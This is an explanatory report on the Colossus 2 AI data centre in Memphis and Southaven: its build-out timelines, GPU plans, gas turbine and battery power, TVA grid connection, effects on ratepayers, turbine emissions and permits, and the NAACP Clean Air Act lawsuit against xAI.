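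The rapid construction has also burdened workers, neighbors and regulators. In October 2026 SpaceX offered employees a 20% pay premium for six-week assignments in Memphis and Southaven, according to a Business Insider report cited in EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). The company has also tried to buy hundreds of nearby homes, both to settle noise complaints and to house construction workers.

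Mississippi's environmental regulator accuses an xAI affiliate of starting earthworks at three sites before a stormwater permit covered them. *SpaceX AI in talks with Mississippi regulators over data center issues* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $6.1 million, at up to $25,000 for each day of violation, and that the company wants a single settlement. A penalty of that size gives xAI little reason to wait for a permit, because it equals about three and a half hours of the $1.25 billion that Anthropic pays SpaceX each month for computing.

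### The rush to finish by the end of 2026

According to the Mississippi governor's office, xAI expected to open MACROHARDRR in February 2026, within two months of buying it. An April image from Epoch AI shows workers only beginning a dry cooler array for a second building at Colossus 2, and that building is probably MACROHARDRR. By mid-June the next expansion, of at least 220,000 GPUs, was running. Musk planned to put 220,000 GPUs in MACROHARDRR, so it may hold most of that expansion. If so, xAI began using the building at most five and a half months after buying it.

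The next building, Minihard, is new. Its roof is probably the one Epoch AI saw half finished in June. SemiAnalysis estimated in November that construction would take about five months.

Musk then announced two more sites in Southaven. Spam, a warehouse that once stored the canned meat, will be used to run finished models. Gun Range, a former police and fire training ground across from the power plant, will be used to train new ones. The city gave xAI the land in exchange for 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million toward new city buildings (Strebig, 2026, *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*). "They made an offer the city couldn't really refuse," Alderman Charlie Hoots said. On 1 September the aldermen approved a design of about 660,000 square feet. Hoots cast the only vote against it because he was concerned that "a lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished."

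Musk posted that Gun Range would be operating by the end of November and Spam in December (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). Before the post, Harress had asked the company, eight Southaven officials and the state regulator to confirm the plans for Spam, and none gave him an answer. On Musk's schedule, Gun Range would open three months after its design was approved. SemiAnalysis estimated that construction would take four months.

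ServerNews lists the number of GPUs planned for each site. Macrohard here appears to be the original Whitehaven warehouse.

| Site | Building | Planned GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Macrohard | Existing warehouse | 330,000 |
| MACROHARDRR | Existing building | 220,000 |
| Minihard | New | 220,000 |
| Gun Range and Spam | Two new buildings and a converted warehouse | about 420,000 |

These 1.19 million GPUs would need about 2.7 gigawatts of IT power, based on the server power SpaceX reports and Epoch AI's allowance for other computing equipment. Epoch AI's estimate in early December was 1.246 gigawatts. To meet Musk's year-end target, xAI would have to add more than 1.4 gigawatts in under a month. It added 0.456 gigawatts in the ten weeks between Epoch AI's April and June estimates. Much of the new equipment could already be in place but not yet powered, but a delay into 2027 looks likely.

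SpaceX's formal target is much easier to meet. The company promised investors more than 2 gigawatts of nameplate capacity across all sites by the end of the year. That capacity rose from 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June to 1.7 at the end of September, and another quarter of growth at the same pace would bring it to about 2.0.

### The plan for 10 gigawatts, then 13

SpaceX's plans for 2027 are far larger. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk set a goal of closer to 10 gigawatts of computing capacity than 5. He also gave a "tentative target" of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling, and expected about 15 if there were delays. The power and cooling figures are higher because that equipment has to support more than the chips and needs spare capacity.

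Analysts at SemiAnalysis take the plan seriously. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) estimated that it would cost $300 to $500 billion in 2027 alone. Three months later, *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) said that SpaceX had raised its plan to about 13 gigawatts. The analysts counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction and said they had identified sites for more than 9. Some of this capacity would be at Starbase, SpaceX's launch site in Texas. SemiAnalysis is a consultancy that sells the database behind these estimates.

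SpaceX would have to build far faster than it ever has. It added 1.0 gigawatt in the year to June 2026. Adding 13 gigawatts over a year and a half, the period SemiAnalysis uses, would require almost nine times that pace. Chips are one constraint. The Decoder calculates that the 10-gigawatt goal alone could take more than two million of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin GPUs. Musk said only that SpaceX expects "a very significant percentage" of Nvidia's output.

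Electricity may be the tighter limit. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that Musk controlled slightly more than 8 gigawatts, less than the planned data centers need. They also wrote that SpaceX often identifies a site's power supply only after construction has begun. This risky approach worked at Colossus 2, where xAI could place turbines on the site of an old power plant a few miles away. SpaceX would now have to repeat it at several sites at once, while turbine makers are sold out.

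SemiAnalysis has been too optimistic about Musk's schedule before. In September 2025, it thought Colossus 2 could reach a gigawatt in about three months, roughly nine months after xAI bought the warehouse. By Epoch AI's estimates, it took about 14 months from the purchase.

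## How Colossus 2 gets its electricity

Colossus 2 started up on gas turbines in Mississippi because the grid could not supply it in time. xAI then added one of the world's largest batteries, and on 29 November 2026 Musk announced a grid connection that he said would bring almost a gigawatt more. The turbines and the grid together can probably run the site at the size Epoch AI estimated in early December. The known power supply is too small for Musk's goal of doubling the site's computing capacity by January.

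### What the grid could offer in 2025

Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city utility, buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). TVA's board votes on requests for more than 100 megawatts, and in November 2024 it approved 150 megawatts for Colossus 1. Jeff Lyash, TVA's chief executive at the time, said the agency could not refuse such a request from a local utility because it has "an obligation to serve," according to LPM (2024), a Kentucky public radio organization. He said TVA could still decide when to supply the power and on what conditions.

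Colossus 2's first cluster alone has about 335 megawatts of facility power, more than twice all the grid power approved for Colossus 1. The local supply barely grew over the next two years. In August 2026, MLGW was still providing less than 160 megawatts to the two Memphis campuses combined, according to a Commercial Appeal report relayed by Voltgrid News. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 then had about 1,800 megawatts of facility power between them, so MLGW could meet at most 9% of their peak demand.

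Connecting a gigawatt data center to the grid takes years. The utility has to study which lines and substations it would overload, which Musk says takes a year by itself. Someone then has to build the missing lines and transformers, and the utility may also need another power plant. TVA plans a 1.5-gigawatt gas plant, but it won't open until 2032 or shortly before, according to *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff* (DiGangi, 2026).

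Other regions have the same problem. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centers will add 21 gigawatts in 2026 and 84 gigawatts by 2030, faster than the grid can grow. It forecasts that well over half of new data centers will use their own power plants from 2028.

Colossus 2 got its large grid connection nearly 21 months after xAI bought the warehouse and 13 months after the first cluster started. If xAI had waited for that connection, the chips would have sat idle for over a year.

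### The power plant in Southaven

xAI's substitute for the grid begins with natural gas. Small gas turbines turn roughly 35% of the energy in their fuel into electricity, so a gigawatt of output requires

1 GW ÷ 0.35 = 2.9 GW of gas,

or about 230 million cubic feet a day. Only a pipeline can deliver that much. This is one attraction of the former Duke Energy site in Southaven, since old power plant sites often have a gas supply and transmission lines close by.

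A gas turbine works much like a jet engine. It compresses air, burns gas in it, and uses the hot exhaust to spin a shaft that drives a generator. The first turbines xAI brought in are small enough to travel by truck, and a rental company can deliver one as soon as it has one free. A utility would normally prefer a few large turbines that also use the waste heat to make steam, because such a plant can convert around 60% of the gas's energy into electricity, but large plants take years to build. Small units also make a breakdown less disruptive, since losing one turbine out of 60 cuts output by less than 2%.

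The main supplier is Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a company listed in New York that rents out turbines. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that about 400 megawatts of Solaris's 600-megawatt fleet served xAI, and that xAI accounted for 1,140 of the 1,700 megawatts Solaris had in its fleet and on order. About 240 of those 1,140 megawatts were for Colossus 1, and the other 900 were to belong to a joint venture owned 50.1% by Solaris and 49.9% by xAI.

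SemiAnalysis found seven 35-megawatt turbines in Southaven at that point, or 245 megawatts in all, although satellite images suggest xAI was still connecting them. Those turbines could have supplied the first cluster's average load, but not its peak. The number of turbines then grew quickly.

| Date | Turbines in Southaven | Combined capacity |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 7, counted by SemiAnalysis | 245 MW |
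| Mid-May 2026 | 59, counted by Cleanview | about 1,300 MW |
| July 2026 | 69 temporary units | about 1,500 MW, if they were of the same average size as in May |
| July 2027 (planned) | 41 permanent units | about 1,240 MW |

The July count comes from Scientific American, as cited in Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026). As late as December, Focal News reported "more than two dozen" turbines, which is probably an old figure.

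By May 2026 the plant's capacity exceeded the joint venture's 900 megawatts. Solaris had another 425 megawatts that no customer had yet reserved, and SemiAnalysis had predicted that xAI would take them. That would bring the total to 1,325 megawatts, close to what Cleanview saw. Solaris was also renting turbines from other companies to deliver sooner, so some of the plant's turbines may have belonged to those companies.

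Mississippi regulators have approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines, though opponents have contested the permit. The permanent units average about 30 megawatts each, similar to the mobile turbines they will replace. Under an agreement with the state, xAI could start removing the mobile turbines in August 2026 and must have them all off the site by July 2027, according to Benzinga's *SpaceXAI Agrees To Pull Temporary Turbines Near Memphis* (2026). The mobile turbines may be used elsewhere, since Knuhtsen and colleagues list relocating mobile turbines among the ways SpaceX plans to power its new data centers.

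If xAI keeps 25% extra for servicing, the top of the range Musk gave, the permanent plant could dependably supply

1,240 MW ÷ 1.25 = 992 MW.

Hot weather reduces the turbines' output further because warm air is less dense, so they take in less of it. Output can fall by 10% or more on a summer afternoon, when the data center's chillers need the most electricity.

### From the turbines to the racks

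Power lines carry the electricity a few miles north from Southaven to the Whitehaven warehouse. SemiAnalysis identified the first ones as medium-voltage lines, which usually operate at up to about 35 kilovolts. They are quick to build, but they need more current than high-voltage lines to carry the same power. A gigawatt takes about 16,500 amperes at 35 kilovolts and only 1,150 at 500 kilovolts. Heat losses in a wire grow with the square of the current, so the same wire would lose about 200 times as much energy at 35 kilovolts. Over a few miles, xAI could handle the current by running many circuits side by side, but bringing a gigawatt from more distant power plants requires high-voltage transmission.

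At the data center, transformers lower the voltage, and power supplies in the racks convert the electricity to the direct current that chips use. The batteries are next to the buildings. Focal News reports that the campus also has backup diesel generators.

### What the batteries do

A Megapack is a shipping-container-sized battery made by Tesla, another of Musk's companies. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports 720 of them in a satellite image from July 2026. Company and utility executives had already called the installation the nation's biggest battery, but neither Tesla nor xAI has published its specifications. In November, SemiAnalysis counted 1,377 Megapacks with a total capacity of nearly 6 gigawatt-hours. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the total capacity at 5.9 gigawatt-hours and describe the batteries as "already being installed,"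 so some may not have been working yet.

At 5.9 gigawatt-hours, the full set could carry a one-gigawatt load for

5.9 GWh ÷ 1 GW = 5.9 hours.

The real time would be a little shorter, because batteries lose some energy and operators rarely drain them completely.

The batteries' most constant job is to smooth the swings in demand as the chips calculate and pause, which could exceed 400 megawatts in a single job on 440,000 GPUs. Very little energy is involved. A 400-megawatt drop that lasts half a second comes to

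400 MW × 0.5 s = 200 megajoules, or 56 kilowatt-hours,

which is less than many electric cars store. The hard part is absorbing and releasing it fast enough. A Megapack that takes four hours to empty can deliver about 1.1 megawatts. To hold the turbines at a steady output, the batteries would have to absorb 200 megawatts during each pause and supply 200 while the chips calculate, so around 190 Megapacks would have to take part.

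Without batteries, the turbines would have to absorb the swings in the cluster's power demand. Owen (2026), in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35*, summarizes a CNBC documentary from July 2026 as showing that Colossus's load was wrecking its gas turbines and forced xAI back to the grid. The damage is plausible, because a small private plant has to follow every swing by itself, while a large grid spreads it over hundreds of generators. But xAI did not give up on turbines, since it went from seven in Southaven to 69.

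Batteries can also take over the load of a 35-megawatt turbine within a fraction of a second if it breaks down. If a spare turbine needs ten minutes to start, the batteries have to supply about 6 megawatt-hours in the meantime, a thousandth of the total.

The batteries' largest use, measured in energy, is to let the site stop drawing from the grid when demand is highest. xAI can charge them at night and discharge them during the evening peak. Novaknown says they could keep the campus off the grid for four hours when TVA asks. Replacing 950 megawatts for that long would take 3.8 gigawatt-hours. The 720 Megapacks in place in July held about 3.3 gigawatt-hours, according to Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*. That is slightly too little, but the full 5.9 gigawatt-hours would leave about a third in reserve.

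Over a whole day, batteries return slightly less electricity than they take in, so they can't make up for a power plant that is too small.

### The connection to TVA

Musk posted on 29 November that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA "at half a megavolt," or 500 kilovolts. It was unclear from his post whether any electricity was flowing. According to Focal News, TVA replied on X with "Welcome aboard, SpaceX," pointed to the site's batteries, and promised that the grid would stay reliable and electricity affordable. The next day, The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* described the two as officially linked.

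TVA's post confirms the connection but doesn't give its size. The only formal approval on record dates from 20 August 2026. A press release from TVA (2026) lists it as "Approved Load Greater than 100 megawatts," without naming a customer. The Commercial Appeal identified the customer as MZX Tech, the xAI affiliate that owns the Colossus 2 land and the Southaven power plant.

The hundred megawatts in that approval may be only the threshold above which the board has to vote, in which case the approved load could be anything up to Musk's gigawatt. Faisal's article puts the approved load at 150 megawatts, on top of the 150 approved in 2024. Its figures need some caution, because it also says Colossus 2 began operating in September 2026, which is about a year too late. If 150 is right, Musk's gigawatt may be what the new line can carry. TVA may have guaranteed only a small part of that and could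 supply the rest when it has electricity to spare.

TVA has disclosed some of the terms. Its spokesman Dan Pratt told The Commercial Appeal that MZX Tech would buy power directly from TVA instead of through MLGW. It will pay a new rate for data centers above 5 megawatts, which the newspaper described as a 10% increase. SpaceX also has to build the transmission lines and transformers that serve the site, which is probably why the site was connected only 101 days after the board's approval. SpaceX has also offered to pay for grid work elsewhere, including $3.6 billion of upgrades for a data center it plans in Arizona.

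TVA has not said how often it can interrupt the supply to Colossus 2, for how long, or how much of the load it can cut. For Colossus 1, Lyash said in 2024 that xAI had agreed to install Megapacks and to show that it could reduce its load within 30 minutes of a request from TVA. Hardiman, in *TVA board to vote on powering xAI*, cited an unnamed person who said the company planned to be "fully interruptible," meaning its load would drop to zero if the grid was under stress. TVA's emphasis on the batteries suggests a similar arrangement for Colossus 2.

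### Is there enough power?

A rough budget compares the site's peak demand with the power it can reliably get. Demand is IT power multiplied by 1.4, Epoch AI's default for cooling and electrical losses. The turbine figures assume a fifth of the plant's capacity is kept in reserve to provide Musk's 25% margin. In the TVA column, "almost a gigawatt" is counted as 950 megawatts. The budget leaves out MLGW's small supply because Colossus 1 probably needs most of it.

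| Date and size of the site | Peak demand | Turbines | TVA | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early December 2026, 1,246 MW of IT power | 1,740 MW | 1,200 MW | 950 MW | about 400 MW spare |
| January 2027, 2,500 MW (Musk's plan) | 3,500 MW | 1,200 MW | 950 MW | 1,350 MW short |
| July 2027, 1,531 MW (Epoch AI's projection for February) | 2,140 MW | 990 MW | 950 MW | about 200 MW short |
| July 2027, 2,500 MW | 3,500 MW | 990 MW | 950 MW | about 1,560 MW short |

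The first row helps explain the timing of the grid connection. Without the connection, the site would have been about 540 megawatts short at peak, or 240 megawatts short with all 69 turbines running. Average demand is lower, probably 1,050 to 1,400 megawatts, so xAI could have managed on turbines most of the time, but it would have had little room to add more chips.

Musk's plan for January looks much harder to power. xAI might have more power than the table suggests if it has finished the permanent turbines and kept the mobile ones. With all 110 running, less the same margin, the turbines would supply about 2,190 megawatts, bringing the total to 3,140. That is below the peak demand of 3,500 but would cover average demand, and cooling takes less electricity in winter. SpaceX could therefore switch on 2.5 gigawatts of IT equipment in January if nearly all of its planned power supply were available.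 The public record doesn't show how many of the permanent turbines were ready.

Power supply will tighten further in July 2027, when the last mobile turbines have to leave. SemiAnalysis says the site could then be short by more than 300 megawatts. The table shows a shortfall of 200 megawatts, based on a site only slightly bigger than today's. Musk's own target implies a far larger gap than either. All these figures depend on the TVA connection delivering its full 950 megawatts. If the guaranteed supply is 150 megawatts, even the smaller site would be about 1,000 megawatts short whenever TVA had no extra power to sell.

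By then, xAI would also find it harder to meet a request from TVA to cut demand. If the smaller site ran at full load without the grid, the batteries would have to supply about 1,150 megawatts and would be empty in roughly five hours.

To close the gap, SpaceX could ask Mississippi for more permanent turbines or negotiate a larger supply from TVA. It could also slow the chips down on hot afternoons, since Meta found that its GB200s lose little performance when their power is cut modestly. Musk says turbine makers have sold out through 2030, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that newer suppliers, such as Bloom Energy and Wärtsilä, had filled much of the shortfall more easily than many people had feared.

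### Other customers and their bills

People in the region worried about xAI's effect on the grid before Colossus 2 existed. The Southern Environmental Law Center objected in *TVA dismisses community concerns, approves power agreement for controversial xAI facility* (2024) that Colossus 1 would strain TVA's system. The new connection is more than six times the 150 megawatts at issue then. Faisal puts Memphis's peak demand at around 2 gigawatts, so Colossus 2 could increase it by almost half.

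TVA has to have enough power plants for the hour of the year with the highest demand. If SpaceX uses the batteries to stay off the grid in that hour, TVA can serve it at other times with plants that would otherwise run below capacity, and doesn't need to build more. This is the best argument for the batteries. It is weaker in a long cold spell, when demand can stay high for days, because the batteries run out after several hours and recharging them adds to the load.

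TVA is short of capacity. It is building 4,120 megawatts of new plants and considering another 3,000, and in its long-term plan it expects to need 11 to 32 gigawatts by 2040. SpaceX's connection equals nearly a quarter of the capacity under construction. Meanwhile, TVA is postponing the retirement of its coal plants, which *TVA welcomes data centers, but at a price* (Myers, 2026) describes as expensive.

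TVA's other customers could have to cover the cost of plants built for data centers if TVA charges the data centers too little, or if they leave before the plants are paid off. SpaceX may be able to leave more easily than most because it owns part of a gas plant next door. TVA says its new rate will keep households and manufacturers from subsidizing data centers. It has also signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a national promise that large users will cover the full cost of serving them. The market research firm IIR points out that the pledge may not bind most of the companies that signed it, because state regulators set those companies' rates. TVA's board sets its own rates, so it has the power to keep the pledge.

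Data centers drove a $220 million increase in TVA's net income, to $965 million, in the first nine months of its 2026 fiscal year, according to *Data center power sales drive $220M increase in TVA’s net income* (DiGangi, 2026). Selling more electricity from existing plants spreads their fixed costs over more customers, which can hold rates down. That advantage shrinks once TVA has to build new plants. Existing rates partly reflect plants TVA built long ago at lower prices, so a 10% increase may not cover the cost of new ones.

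TVA told The Daily Memphian that the connection should not affect rates or power supply in Memphis. SpaceX is paying for the lines and buying power directly from TVA, which gives the city some protection because MLGW doesn't have to finance any of the new equipment. But MLGW's customers still pay for TVA's power plants through the wholesale price. Neither TVA nor SpaceX immediately answered when Focal News asked about the expected peak load and how they would keep the cost off household bills.

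## Air permits, pollution and the lawsuits over the turbines

xAI has powered Colossus 2 since 2025 with gas turbines that had no air permits. It relied on Mississippi's view that turbines on trailers are mobile and temporary, and therefore exempt. On 30 October 2026 a federal judge rejected that view and let a lawsuit by the NAACP go ahead. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. By the plaintiffs' calculations the turbines could be among the country's largest sources of smog-forming pollution, but there appear to be no public measurements of what the neighbors actually breathe.

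### What the Clean Air Act requires

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much of certain pollutants the outdoor air may contain, and each state writes a plan for staying within the limits. Once the EPA approves a state's plan, federal courts can enforce it, which is why a dispute about Mississippi's permit rules is before a federal judge.

Under the rules described in the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), the owner of a large new plant must first calculate its "potential to emit," roughly what it would release if it ran at full capacity all year. A plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant is a major source. In a county that officially meets the air standards, as Southaven's does, the owner of a major source needs a permit before construction starts.

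To get a permit for a large plant, the owner has to show with a computer model that the plant won't push pollution above the federal limits. The public can comment on the application. The regulator then sets emission limits based on the best available control technology, taking cost into account. Smaller plants still need a state construction permit unless an exemption applies. Separate rules cover especially toxic pollutants such as formaldehyde, for which the threshold is only 10 tons a year.

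All this can take many months. xAI had its first turbines on site three days after Mississippi told it that no permit was necessary.

### The exemption for mobile and temporary engines

Mississippi exempts "mobile sources" from construction permits. The term mainly means vehicles, but federal rules treat some portable engines similarly. A contractor's generator that moves between building sites can count as a "nonroad engine" if it stays at each site for less than 12 months.

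On 25 July 2025, xAI's vice president of operations, Brent Mayo, told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that the company could install its turbines without permits. The department agreed four days later, calling the turbines exempt because each would stay on a flatbed trailer and leave within 12 months.

The NAACP argues that the department had no power to grant this exemption. Mississippi's rules list 15 categories of exempt equipment, and none is for temporary use. The Clean Air Act's definition of a nonroad engine also excludes anything that has to meet the EPA's standards for new stationary sources. Those standards apply to gas turbines that burn at least 10 million British thermal units (BTU) of fuel an hour. Under the standards, a turbine is stationary if it doesn't propel itself while working, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability."

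The smallest turbines in Southaven generate 13 megawatts each. If they turn 35% of their fuel's energy into electricity, each burns

13 MW ÷ 0.35 = 37 MW of gas, or about 127 million BTU an hour,

which is more than 12 times the threshold. They are also hard to move. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, a law firm's summary of the case, relays the plaintiffs' description of machines 100 feet long that weigh more than 200,000 pounds. xAI laid concrete pads under them.

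The EPA addressed the question in January 2026, when it issued new emission standards for gas turbines. *Wiki/Primary documents*, an anonymous collection of records on the dispute, dates the final rule to 15 January and describes it as closing the "nonroad engine" loophole. Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the EPA ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run. Drone footage from the news organization Floodlight showed turbines running in Southaven nearly two weeks later.

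The rule probably mattered mainly because it removed doubt about whether the turbines needed permits. The older standards already contained the wording about vehicles, so the NAACP can argue that the turbines xAI installed in 2025 needed permits all along. When xAI installed those, it could at least point to the state's letter, but the turbines it added after January went against the EPA's stated position.

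### The precedent at Colossus 1

xAI had already used the same approach in Memphis. By August 2024 it had 16 turbines at Colossus 1, with a capacity of about 105 megawatts, and no air permit. By the end of March 2025 there were 35, with 421 megawatts. Environmental groups counted them in aerial photographs.

The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, had accepted that portable turbines didn't need a permit if they stayed for less than a year. In July 2025 it gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. The permit limits their nitrogen oxide emissions to 87 tons a year, whereas the NAACP says the original 16 turbines could have emitted hundreds of tons.

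The NAACP and another group appealed. According to *Wiki/Primary documents*, the county's air pollution board voted six to one on 15 December 2025 to dismiss the appeal as moot, meaning a decision would no longer have any practical effect. The dismissal apparently left the exemption unresolved.

By then xAI had extended the dispute to Mississippi. Mayo wrote to the state's regulator in the same month that Shelby County issued its permit. According to the NAACP, he had told a public meeting that xAI would be "copying and pasting" what it did at Colossus 1.

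### From three turbines to 69

The first three Southaven turbines arrived on 1 August 2025. An aerial photograph from 31 October shows 18, and thermal imaging showed at least nine of them running that day. In December, xAI's consultant told the state that nine more would bring the total to 27.

Meanwhile, xAI applied for a permit for a separate permanent plant on the same property. Nobody spoke in favor of it at a public hearing in February 2026, but the Mississippi Permit Board approved it unanimously on 10 March. The NAACP quotes correspondence between federal and state environmental officials about the "rush to get this permit finalized." The permit covers 41 turbines with a combined capacity of 1,200 megawatts. They are different models from the 27 turbines already on site, so the permit didn't cover any of those.

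xAI kept adding temporary turbines. On 6 May, the plaintiffs' lawyers said it had brought in six more, in Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. Court filings put the total at 57 by the middle of that month, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

In July, Reuters reported a total of 59 turbines. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, traced that figure to emails from the regulator. Later that month, state regulators counted 69, according to Gaffney, who puts their capacity at about 1,775 megawatts. That is more than the roughly 1,500 megawatts they would have if they matched the average size of the turbines seen in May.

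On 31 July the company announced its agreement with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The state's original letter had required the company to remove the first three by the next day, 1 August 2026. The agreement gave the company up to another year, until after the permanent plant was due to open in early 2027.

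xAI had powered down 11 turbines by the end of August, according to *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility* (Bennett, 2026). At least 18 turbines would have been on site for a year by the end of October, and there appears to be no public count of how many of those have been removed.

### What the turbines emit

The main pollutant in the case is nitrogen oxides, or NOx, which form when nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine in a hot flame. They irritate the lungs, and sunlight helps turn them into ozone, the main ingredient of smog. They also contribute to fine particles (PM2.5), which are small enough to get deep into the lungs. The turbines emit some PM2.5 directly, along with carbon monoxide and formaldehyde.

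The table gives emissions in tons a year. The first column comes from the NAACP's April 2026 complaint, and the second from Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), published in October after the plant had grown. The third is the state's limit for the permanent plant.

| | 27 temporary turbines | Enlarged temporary plant | 41 permanent turbines | Major-source threshold |
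|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 495 MW | about 1,775 MW in July | 1,200 MW | none |
| NOx | 1,700 | over 5,000 | 423 | 250 |
| Carbon monoxide | 580 | not stated | not stated | 250 |
| PM2.5 | 180 | over 400 | not stated | 250 |
| Formaldehyde | 19 | over 47 | not stated | 10 |

The figures for the temporary turbines are the plaintiffs' calculations of the most the plant could emit, not measurements from the exhaust stacks. Actual emissions should be lower, because some turbines are always idle or running below full power. But even if the 27 turbines ran at half power on average and emissions fell in proportion, they would release 850 tons of NOx a year, which is still over the threshold. The legal test uses potential emissions anyway, unless a permit limits how much the plant can run.

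xAI did install some pollution controls. Fourteen of the 27 turbines have selective catalytic reduction, which mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst that turns NOx into nitrogen and water. The other 13 inject water to cool the flame, so less NOx forms in the first place. Those 13 are the larger machines and account for 313 of the 495 megawatts. The NAACP says the best available controls could cut their NOx by about 90%. It also objects that xAI's controls are voluntary, so no regulator can penalize the company for switching them off.

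The permanent plant gives an idea of what a permit can achieve. For each megawatt of capacity, the maximum NOx is

- temporary turbines: 1,700 ÷ 495 = 3.4 tons a year
- permanent turbines: 423 ÷ 1,200 = 0.35 tons a year.

The permanent plant is allowed to emit only about a tenth as much NOx per megawatt as xAI's first 27 turbines could emit. The comparison is reasonably fair because both figures are upper limits, although the plaintiffs estimated the turbines' figure and the regulator set the plant's. Under the permanent plant's standard, those 27 turbines could have emitted no more than about 175 tons of NOx a year.

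### Who lives nearby, and what is known about their health

The nearest homes are half a mile from the turbines and an elementary school is a mile away, according to Earthjustice. Nine schools and at least ten churches are within three miles. About 39% of Southaven's residents are Black, as are more than half of those in neighboring Horn Lake. Stanciuc reports that about 94% of residents within five miles are Black, but the figure covers only the Tennessee side.

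The general health risks of these pollutants are well established. Nitrogen dioxide and ozone can trigger asthma attacks, fine particles contribute to heart attacks and early deaths, and formaldehyde can cause cancer. But emissions in tons per year don't measure how much of a pollutant people inhale, which depends on stack height, exhaust temperature and wind. Ozone takes time to form, so some of the people most exposed to it may live many miles downwind.

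The usual way to estimate exposure is to model how the plume spreads and then check the results against air monitors. A permit would have required xAI to do this modeling before it built anything, so the evidence is lacking partly because there was no permit. Modeling the permanent plant wouldn't provide that evidence, because its turbines are different and much cleaner.

Air in the area was already poor. The NAACP cites several years of monitoring that shows ozone above the federal standard in both Memphis and DeSoto County, which includes Southaven. High-ozone days in DeSoto County have become more frequent since 2019. The turbines can't have caused that trend, which began six years before they arrived, but more NOx is a greater concern where ozone is already too high.

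There appears to be no published study of illness caused by the Southaven plant, and one would be hard to do because researchers would have to separate the plant's effects from those of traffic, other industry and the weather. A year of data might show a change in asthma visits if the effect were large, but cancers can take decades to appear. The NAACP members described in the complaint mostly report worry and changed habits. One couple, who live five and a half miles from the turbines, use their garden less and see vulnerable relatives less often. A nurse who lives less than a mile away wears earplugs to sleep.

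Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the plant, told Gaffney that its noise keeps her children awake. Gaffney writes that a $7 million sound wall has done little to help. In a separate proposed class action, residents say the noise has lowered their home values and quality of life, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

### The NAACP's lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter if the government isn't already doing so. For most claims they must first give 60 days' notice. The NAACP sent its notice on 13 February 2026 and sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on 14 April, 60 days later. It asked the court to shut down the turbines until they have permits, order better pollution controls, and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. On 6 May it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines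 while the case continued.

xAI asked the court on 15 June to dismiss the case. It argued that the turbines were exempt, that the NAACP had no right to sue under the Act, and that citizen suits of this kind are unconstitutional. The Justice Department moved to end the case on the same day. Its third-ranking official, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, said that responsibility for enforcing federal law belongs to the executive branch, "not private interest groups." Legal experts told E&E News, in *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*, that this was the opposite of how the system is supposed to work. Congress created citizen suits partly for cases in which the government chooses not to act.

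The department also cited national security. A Pentagon official said in a sworn declaration that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work, Gaffney reports. The Pentagon had also awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, said xAI's $20 billion investment would create thousands of jobs and keep other customers' electricity rates from rising, and that stopping the turbines would cause "immediate and substantial disruption to the state's economy," according to DeSoto County News. These arguments are about the harm a shutdown would do, which has no bearing on whether xAI needed a permit.

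In July, the government added the EPA's administrator to its motion, correcting what *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) called an apparent mistake. In September, it appealed before Judge Debra Brown had ruled, treating the lack of a ruling as a denial. The appeals court declined to pause the case, and Brown later called the appeal premature, according to *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (The Dispute Index, 2026).

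On 19 October Brown ruled that the EPA's administrator could join the case but could not end it. She found no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act that gives the government the power to do so. Within days the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government does have that power (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

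On 30 October, Brown rejected all of xAI's arguments. She held that the NAACP had the right to sue, that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's plan, and that citizen suits are constitutional because the plaintiffs act on their own behalf and don't exercise government power. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that xAI had also pointed to the state's letter. Brown accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but said the regulator's view didn't bind the court.

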